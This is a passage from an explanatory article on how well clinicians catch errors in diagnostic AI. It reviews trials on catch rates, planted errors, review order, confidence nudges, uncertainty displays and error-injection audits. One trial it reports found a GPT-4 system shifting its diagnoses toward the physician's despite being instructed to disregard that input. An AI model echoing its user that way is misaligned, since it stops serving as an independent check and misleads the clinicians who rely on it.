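In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used many different AI systems, and in more than 95% of the human–AI combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small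 samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The Moscow radiologists fit the first pattern, and the physicians in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial fit the second.

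Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one research group, in which the AI was right 73% of the time:

- In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with AI 90%.
- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with AI 69%.

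Since e was 27% in both tasks, the difference must come from c and f. The bird group raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. The hotel group lowered accuracy by four points, so they must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some errors.

These results may understate what experienced users can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same research and found that a typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), although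 neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Feedback may be harder to provide in a hospital, where a radiologist might wait months to learn whether a nodule was cancer, or never find out.

A newer trial shows more directly that accuracy is lost between the AI's suggestion and the doctor's final answer. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. The doctors could list three diagnoses for each written case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their list. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

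In 178 cases, the doctors' first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. If GPT-5's 77.1% also applied to the mix of cases that the AI group completed, the formula gives a false override rate of at least 25%, even assuming the doctors corrected none of GPT-5's errors. In many of these "overrides", the doctors probably just kept the answer they had already written down.

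The AI group's first answers were also worse than those of the group without AI (25.4% against 37.2%). Some doctors may have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming, though the AI group also had less experience. Either way, the 20-point difference between the two groups is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group. Bentegeac and colleagues also note that the group without AI had no other references to consult, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in a hospital. They report a similar ranking in *From Tool to Teammate*, where physicians who worked with a customised GPT-4 did better than those with conventional references but no better than the model alone.

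*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested spoken consultations rather than written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients, with or without an assistant from Medsys AI that runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. One of the three authors works for the company. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between doctors using the assistant and the assistant alone, but the study was small enough to miss a considerable difference.

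Counting only the first diagnosis on each doctor's list gives a less favourable result. The assistant's leading suggestion was right in 89 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the doctors put it first in 73 of those 89. They had 79 correct first diagnoses, so they corrected the assistant at most six times and dropped up to 16 of its correct answers. This comparison may favour the assistant, because the researchers sometimes had to match a doctor's single first diagnosis against more than one suggestion that the assistant rated as highly likely.

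The study also shows why it is hard to tell automation bias from overlapping errors. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In the comparison group, the assistant's suggestions were hidden from the doctors, who still gave the same wrong answer in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Many of the shared errors would therefore have happened anyway, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

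Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 8 points. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact. They defined a case as hard if doctors without the assistant did badly on it, then compared the assisted doctors with those same results. If the unassisted doctors did badly on a case by chance, it would count as hard and then seem to benefit from AI.

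*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) contrasts findings of this kind with the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. It also acknowledges that such studies don't capture the breadth of clinical practice. Goh and colleagues made a similar point about their own trial, in which clinicians collected and summarised the information before it was given to GPT-4. They warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician.

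Research in working hospitals has not yet filled this gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to May 2026 in which clinicians used AI in live adult care and found only nine that met its criteria. One of the nine was a trial of a language model, in which 50 physicians worked on standardised cases rather than treating patients.

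## How often do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Catch rates are hard to measure in routine care, because good software makes few errors and a hospital may not learn about them for months. Most of the evidence therefore comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases. In several of these studies, the researchers planted wrong advice. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments clinicians missed most of the AI's errors, while one trial found harm from wrong advice in only 0.2% of readings. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers divide by all cases and others only by the cases in which the AI was wrong.

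### Planted errors in mammograms and written cases

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

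The catch rate is the accuracy on cases with wrong advice, so the inexperienced radiologists caught about 20% of the errors and the very experienced ones about 46%. When the AI's suggestion was right, the inexperienced group still gave wrong answers on about 20% of the mammograms and the very experienced group on about 18%. Under the break-even condition, review by the inexperienced group would make the diagnosis more accurate only if the AI was wrong on more than about 51% of mammograms, compared with about 28% for the very experienced group.

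Those false override rates are high partly because radiologists rate mammograms on a scale of suspicion, and two competent readers can choose neighbouring categories. The comparison also can't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion, and some of the 12 may have been difficult.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations with planted errors for three of the six cases.

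Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered ones. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given flawed recommendations, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of flawed advice in the other three. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, and all six cases were equally hard, the physicians given flawed advice were right on about 62% of the cases with planted errors. A wrong recommendation would then lower the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 29 points, twice the 14-point difference between the group averages.

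The 62% is also a rough estimate of the catch rate, and probably too high. Using ChatGPT was voluntary, so some physicians may have been counted as catching errors they never saw. All the physicians had taken the course and had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, or whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which appraised both the mammogram experiment and a trial of physicians trained in AI literacy, concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

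### When the AI gets worse during the session

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians would notice if an AI system stopped working properly. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

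The participants' average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught an average of 58.3% of the AI's errors there. That is higher than the mammogram figures, but a heart sound could only be normal or abnormal, so a participant who ignored the AI and guessed at random would have caught about half of the errors.

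Review was also unhelpful while the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI was right on 90% of sounds, but participants using it were right on only 81.5%. They must have overridden at least 9% of its correct recommendations, and about 21% if they also caught all of its errors.

In the later blocks, the participants did better than the failing AI but worse than they would have done alone. Schlicker and colleagues could make the second comparison because half of the participants judged each sound before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. The accuracy of these first answers didn't fall significantly as the AI got worse, so fatigue and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline. Participants in this group often abandoned a correct first answer.

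The researchers had expected judging first to protect against this, but in the last block the participants who judged first were right on only 52.1% of sounds, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. This may be because their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. People who believe a system is 96% accurate may reasonably blame themselves when they keep disagreeing with it.

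The reversal could be due to chance. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval of −2 to 27 points for the 12.5-point gap. The experiment therefore offers no sign that judging first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. Other ways of arranging the review may work better.

Few participants noticed the failure, even though it was abrupt. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. A real system would more often decline over months, or only for some patients, which should be harder to notice.

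The last block is the least realistic part of the experiment. The researchers also paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice. The participants also had no patient to examine, and a doctor who could see that a patient was breathless might have had more reason to trust what she heard.

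### When physicians can see the outcome

The participants in the heart sound experiment had to judge the AI from its recommendations alone. Physicians might catch more errors if they saw what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total.

In the first, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered, so they had the evidence to discover this.

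On average, they gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. When they later rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

The physicians' own decisions helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover and only about 48% of the others, because fewer of the others received the drug. A physician who looked only at who got better would conclude that the AI was right. To notice the error, she had to compare treated patients across the two groups. She also had little chance to learn how "high sensitivity" patients fared without the drug, since she left only about three of the 30 untreated. This may be why the physicians overrated the drug for that group and were nearly correct about the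 other.

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the physicians again generally trusted the labels and did not realise this.

These experiments don't measure how often doctors catch mistakes, because a meaningless label isn't right or wrong for any one patient. They also exaggerate how much a doctor would depend on the AI at first. The physicians had no test results or medical history, so it was sensible to follow the label until they had evidence against it. The artificial setting is a less likely explanation for their failure to learn, because they saw 60 outcomes in quick succession, much more feedback than Mrs Hale's radiologist would receive.

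### Errors that the AI made by itself

Three recent studies used working AI systems and recorded what clinicians did when those systems made mistakes. In studies with planted errors, by contrast, researchers choose the number and location of the errors.

In a Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, family doctors using a voice-based assistant repeated its mistake in 57% of the consultations where it was wrong, or 20.7% of all 140 assisted consultations. Neither rate measures harm caused by the assistant, because doctors who couldn't see its suggestions often made the same mistakes. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37.

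The doctors corrected at most six (12%) of the assistant's 51 errors. But the researchers had chosen difficult cases as a stress test and barred the doctors from using references, and both choices probably lowered the catch rate. The difficult cases also help explain why the assistant was wrong in as many as 36% of consultations.

The other two studies come from pathology and report much lower figures. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this number before they sequence a tumour such as Mrs Hale's, because a genetic test can miss a variant if the sample has too few tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, assessed the same images with an AI system's predictions.

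The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common sequencing method. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues call this an automation bias rate of 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range an earlier review found in other medical fields. The AI also moved experts from wrong to right 29 times. By this measure, it did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

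The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who estimates 27% today might estimate 23% in two weeks without any advice, and the experts didn't repeat their unassisted estimates to show how often this happens. On the other hand, the 7% leaves out every expert who was wrong without the AI and stayed wrong because the AI agreed.

The experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. They made the same number of harmful changes with and without the time limit (19 of 280 each), but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it). This difference is only suggestive because there were so few harmful changes, but the experts also relied more on the AI overall when they had to hurry.

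The lowest figure comes from a trial of PulmoFoundation, a model that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without the model, four weeks apart. One of the four tasks was to decide whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere, which is close to the question in Mrs Hale's case.

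Pathologists' accuracy across all four tasks was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. In the 5,264 assisted readings, they corrected 477 errors they had made alone and made 32 new ones. Only 12 of the new errors, or 0.2% of assisted readings, came from adopting a wrong answer from the model. This is a strong result in the model's favour for a hospital whose pathologists will read every slide anyway.

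The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 assisted readings where the model was wrong. This catch rate of 21.7% is close to that of the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The pathologists also gave a wrong answer in about 7% of the readings where the model was right, so their final diagnoses were less accurate than the model's answers, which were right in 97.7% of readings.

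### Why the denominator matters so much

The lung pathology trial can produce rates from 0.2% to 77.5%, all of them correct:

| What is counted | Readings | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone, but adopted the model's wrong answer | 12 | All 5,264 assisted readings | 0.2% |
| Right alone, but adopted the model's wrong answer | 12 | The 120 readings with wrong advice | 10% |
| Right alone, but adopted the model's wrong answer | 12 | At most 39 readings with wrong advice in which the pathologist was right alone | At least 31% |
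| Final answer matched the model's wrong answer | 93 | All 5,264 assisted readings | 1.8% |
| Final answer matched the model's wrong answer | 93 | The 120 readings with wrong advice | 77.5% |

The third row covers only readings in which the pathologist had been right without the model, because only then could she abandon a right answer. In 81 of the 93 matching readings, she had already been wrong without the model, so she switched from a right answer in the other 12. She had been right alone in at most 39 readings: those 12, the 26 in which her final answer was right, and one in which she ended up with a different wrong answer. She therefore gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in at least 31% of the readings in which she had been right alone.

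The relationship between the rates is a simple product. Let e again be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let r be the share of those cases in which the clinician would be right alone, and s the share of these right answers that she abandons for the AI's answer. Then

share of all cases harmed = e × r × s

In the lung trial, e is 2.3%. With r at its maximum of 32.5% and s at its minimum of 31%, the result is 0.2%. It is small mostly because of e, which describes the model, and partly because of r, which describes how often people and the model fail on different cases. Only s describes how well the pathologists resisted bad advice.

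The tumour cell study has the same problem, because its 7% rate of automation bias also uses all assisted estimates as the denominator. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, the experts would have seen wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 harmful changes would amount to 27% of those occasions. If it was wrong for ten images, the figure would be 14%. The published rate would be 7% in both cases.

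A hospital can use a rate over all cases to estimate how many of its patients will be affected, but only if it uses the same software for the same task. When Guo and colleagues used PulmoFoundation to predict from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the model was wrong for 103 of 386 patients, or 27%. If pathologists abandoned right answers in 10% of those cases, as they did in the trial, the harm would rise from 0.2% to 2.7% of all cases without any change in how they responded to wrong advice.

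### How planted errors differ from real ones

The lung trial also shows that an AI's own errors tend to fall on cases that people find hard. Pathologists working alone were right in 83.2% of all readings, but in no more than about a third of the readings where the model was wrong. Researchers who plant errors can also put them on cases that most clinicians would get right without help.

Planted errors can therefore exaggerate how often AI turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one, because clinicians have more right diagnoses to begin with. They can also inflate the catch rate, because clinicians are better able to spot them. The catch rates fit this pattern to some extent. They were 58% for the heart sounds and perhaps 62% for the Pakistani physicians, compared with 22% for the lung pathologists and at most 12% for the Spanish doctors, who faced errors that the AI had made by itself. But the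 tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the inexperienced radiologists caught only 20% of planted errors.

Planted errors are also much more common than real ones from a good system. Wrong advice made up 24% of the suggestions in the mammogram experiment, and half of the recommendations in both the Pakistani trial's flawed group and the heart sound session as a whole. Researchers plant errors this often because a realistic rate would produce too few to study. The Pakistani trial produced 264 diagnoses, and at the lung model's error rate of 2.3%, only about six would have involved wrong advice. A study would need about 4,400 readings to observe 100 errors at that rate. The 120 errors in the lung trial came from only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists, so a few unusual cases could have shifted the catch rate considerably.

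Frequent errors raise any rate calculated over all cases. They probably also make clinicians more suspicious of the software than they would be in a hospital. A radiologist who finds an obvious mistake every few scans has more reason to check the next one carefully than one whose software is wrong once in 50 scans. Schlicker and colleagues note that staying vigilant is especially hard when a system has previously performed flawlessly. If so, experiments with many planted errors would overstate the catch rate in routine use, at least for software that is usually right.

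Studies without real patients could overestimate or underestimate how often clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, used eight cases on a website and acknowledges that such a tool poorly captures the risk of a real decision. A radiologist who knows that Mrs Hale could lose part of a lung may look longer at the scan than a volunteer would at a test image. The radiologist can also phone the family doctor or search for an older scan. But she may have 40 more scans waiting and be interrupted during this one, and Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make errors harder to catch.

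The brain scan results from Moscow, which came from routine care, are the clearest exception to these low catch rates. The 100% catch rate there is probably an overestimate, but the type of error may also have made the mistakes easier to catch. Most of the software's errors were false alarms, which a radiologist can often dismiss by looking at the marked spot and seeing that it isn't blood. By contrast, when PulmoFoundation named the wrong type of lung tumour, pathologists had to recognise the right one themselves, on slides that most of them had misread without the AI's help.

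## Which designs of the review step help?

A hospital that can't improve its software can still change how clinicians review the output. A new design helps if it raises the catch rate without raising the false override rate too much. By the break-even formula, if the software is wrong in 5% of cases, raising the catch rate by 20 percentage points makes the final diagnoses 1 point more accurate, but a rise of just over 1 point in the false override rate cancels that gain. A design that makes clinicians more suspicious of every output can therefore make diagnoses less accurate.

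Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024) that vigilance alone is unreliable, and they suggest designs that support it. Researchers have tested some designs of this kind in randomised trials, but the case for others rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

### Who goes first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. The best trial of this approach in diagnosis found no clear advantage.

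Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered using conventional references, pasted in the case with their answers, and then kept or revised those answers. The system could also display a table of where the physician and the AI agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

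The average score was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did and 75% with conventional resources alone. As in the earlier GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, these are percentages of the points on a marking scheme, not of diagnoses that were correct. The difference of 3 percentage points between the two orders has a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with a moderate advantage for putting the AI first or a small one for putting the clinician first.

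The 75% comes from the first answers of the clinician-first group, so the rise to 82% compares the same physicians before and after AI input. Part of the rise could come from taking a second look at the case. Physicians who knew help was coming may also have tried less hard at first, as may have happened in the kidney trial. However, in the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians without AI had a median score of 74% on the same cases, so the baseline doesn't look unusually low.

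The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the clinician-first group (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. They describe the trial as exploratory, and this was one of several comparisons. Within the clinician-first group, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after the physician saw the AI's answer and fell in 8%.

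The AI-first group may have done better because it followed good advice more closely. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so a physician who copied it would usually have scored well. Copying would do harm when the AI was wrong, and the trial did not measure how often physicians caught its errors. Judging before seeing the AI's answer showed no sign of protecting against errors in the heart sound experiment, where the AI became unreliable.

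An unexpected drawback of the clinician-first order was that the AI's answers moved towards the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's input. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is a poor second opinion, since both will tend to miss the same things. Developers could avoid the problem by having the AI finalise its answer before it receives the physician's, and displaying that answer only after the physician has given theirs. Software that reads only the scan, like Mrs Hale's nodule detector, avoids the problem because it never receives the radiologist's opinion.

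It is also unclear which part of the system helped. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to ordinary GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' scores, and Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the better result in their own trial. But the trials also differed in the physicians' experience, since only 8% in the newer trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. Physicians in the newer trial also pasted in each case in full, whereas those in the earlier trial decided what to ask. The newer trial had no group that used the same system without the table of agreements and disagreements, so it can't show what the table added.

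Having radiologists judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may still be worthwhile, because a hospital that also stores their first opinions can calculate how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. This order may add little time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Prompting the clinician to look harder

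Another approach tries to direct the clinician's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the team that ran the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested a "behavioural nudge", a cue that steers people's attention but leaves the decision to them. In the trial, 72 physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

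The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, together with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red.

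Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, it raised scores on the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. Planted errors had lowered the average score by 14 points in the team's earlier trial, so the nudge might undo about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians. The 7.6-point average also combines flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't show how often physicians caught flawed advice or wrongly overrode sound advice.

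The bigger doubt is whether the traffic light would work on errors the AI makes by itself. A model may easily detect an error that a researcher inserted into an otherwise sensible recommendation, but it is less likely to detect a mistake it would have made too. One of the three models rating the advice was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that gave it. Zöller and colleagues found that models agree with one another especially often when they are wrong.

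Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and the light turns red on 45 of the 900 correct outputs. If it turns red on 60 of the wrong outputs, an output without a red light has a 4.5% chance of being wrong (40 of 895). If it turns red on only 20 of them, the chance is 8.6% (80 of 935), close to the 10% for all outputs. In the second case, a physician who relaxed whenever the light was not red would be relying on almost no information.

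Hospitals can also change what they ask reviewers to write down. In the thyroid example, the doctor had to document her reasons for overriding the AI but not for accepting its flag, which made accepting it easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason in both cases, and auditing a sample of agreements to find reviewers who approve everything. Requiring both reasons removes the imbalance, but good software is right most of the time, so most of the extra writing would be about correct outputs. Busy clinicians could also start pasting in the same sentence each time.

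### Showing how uncertain the AI is

A nudge prompts the clinician when to look harder. An uncertainty display can also help her decide how much weight to give the output, if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match actual rates. For example, about 80% of the nodules that the software rates as 80% likely to be cancer should turn out to be cancer.

Suppose the software gives Mrs Hale's nodule an 80% probability of cancer, or odds of 4 to 1. The radiologist then finds an older scan that shows the nodule at the same size. If an unchanged nodule is eight times as common among harmless nodules as among cancers, the odds become 4 to 8, a probability of 33%. If the software had given a probability of 99%, the same scan would have lowered it only to about 93%. As with the plasma cell, the radiologist couldn't tell these two cases apart if the software showed only a label.

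Poor calibration would mislead her. If only 60 of every 100 nodules rated at 80% were cancers, the right starting odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the older scan would lower the probability to about 16%, half of what she would believe. A hospital can check calibration by grouping past cases by predicted probability and comparing the predictions in each group with the share of cases confirmed as cancer, though it needs enough cases in each group.

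Software can also show a set of possible diagnoses that is larger when the model is less certain. Suppose the model gives a 55% probability to a new lung cancer, 30% to bowel cancer that has spread, 10% to an infection and 5% to a scar. A simple rule adds diagnoses in order of probability until the total reaches at least 90%, so this patient's set contains the first three. If another patient has a 93% probability of new lung cancer, the set contains only that diagnosis. Because the model's probabilities may be badly calibrated, developers can use conformal prediction, which involves running the model on cases with known diagnoses that it has not learned from and setting the cut-off so that at least 90% of the sets contain the right answer.

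That 90% is an average and assumes that future patients resemble the test cases. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones, the overall figure is still 90%. A clinician who always chose from the set would be wrong whenever it left out the right diagnosis, so she should treat it as a list to start from, particularly for patients with rare conditions.

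There is much less evidence from clinicians than from mathematics. Gaube and colleagues suggest that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, and Everett and colleagues expect well-calibrated confidence to improve future systems, but neither suggestion comes from a test. Everett's system always listed five diagnoses, so the length of the list did not indicate the model's confidence. The traffic light in the nudge trial is the closest to a tested uncertainty display, but physicians saw it together with the figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy.

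Displaying an AI risk estimate is not a safeguard in itself. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) studied automation bias in 20 radiology residents who received AI risk estimates with written breast imaging cases. More experienced residents had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). For example, if half of the less experienced residents' decisions had shown the bias, about 8% of the more experienced residents' decisions would have. The small sample makes that ratio very uncertain, and the residents read descriptions of the images rather than viewing them. The experiment does suggest that the safety of a display could depend on the reader's experience.

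A better test would compare displays directly, as *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023) did. Five trainee radiologists read the same chest X-rays three times, with a different display of the AI's findings each time and at least a month between sessions. Researchers could use the same design to compare a bare label, a calibrated probability and a set of diagnoses, as long as they included enough wrong outputs to measure how often readers catch them.

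### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The designs so far try to improve the catch rate, which most hospitals have never measured. Airports have a similar problem because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then shows the screener whether she found it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

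A hospital could do something similar with wrong AI outputs. It would take old scans with a confirmed diagnosis, give them fictitious names and alter what the AI appears to have found. For the nodule software, it might delete the mark on a known cancer or add a mark to a harmless blood vessel. Radiologists would read these scans among their ordinary work, and the system would reveal the test before anyone acted on the report. The hospital should also include old scans with correct outputs, so it can estimate the false override rate. Altering the output on a current patient's scan would be simpler but could harm the patient.

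Suppose the department reads 50,000 scans a year, the software is wrong on 1,000 of them, and the hospital plants 100 more errors. The share of wrong outputs rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, so radiologists have little reason to become more suspicious. If they correct 40 of the 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. For a single radiologist who corrects four of ten, the interval is about 17% to 69%. The hospital could therefore judge the department as a whole but not rank its radiologists.

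The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose radiologists correct 70% of false alarms but only 30% of missed nodules, and that 80% of the software's real errors are misses. The true catch rate is then 38%, but a test with equal numbers of each type would give 50%. The hospital can correct for this if it knows the real mix, but not for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, a limit that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out.

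In an experiment outside medicine, how often experts noticed an AI system's errors depended on the kind of error. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then checked the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 51% of false positives but 40% of false negatives, and their detection rate rose from 29% for the smallest errors to 55% for the largest. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's, so a hospital should not count disagreement alone as a caught error.

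The nearest clinical precedent comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average.

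The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, but the gap supports the concern that experiments with many planted errors overstate the share of errors clinicians catch in daily work. Planting a few errors in routine work would give a more realistic figure.

Evans and colleagues planted unusual cases rather than wrong AI outputs, so their study shows that the method is workable but doesn't measure how often radiologists catch AI errors. Published experiments with planted AI errors appear to have been run only in simulations, perhaps partly because of the work involved. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, medical record numbers and medical histories, and block each test case from official interpretation. A test of the multimodal model would also need a scan, a referral note and a sequencing report that could plausibly belong to the same person.

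If the fakes are poor, reviewers may learn to spot the fakes instead of the errors. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged that 34% of the airport images contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Hospitals could avoid some of this by reusing real errors the software has made, with the patient's identity removed.

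### Training and feedback on known weaknesses

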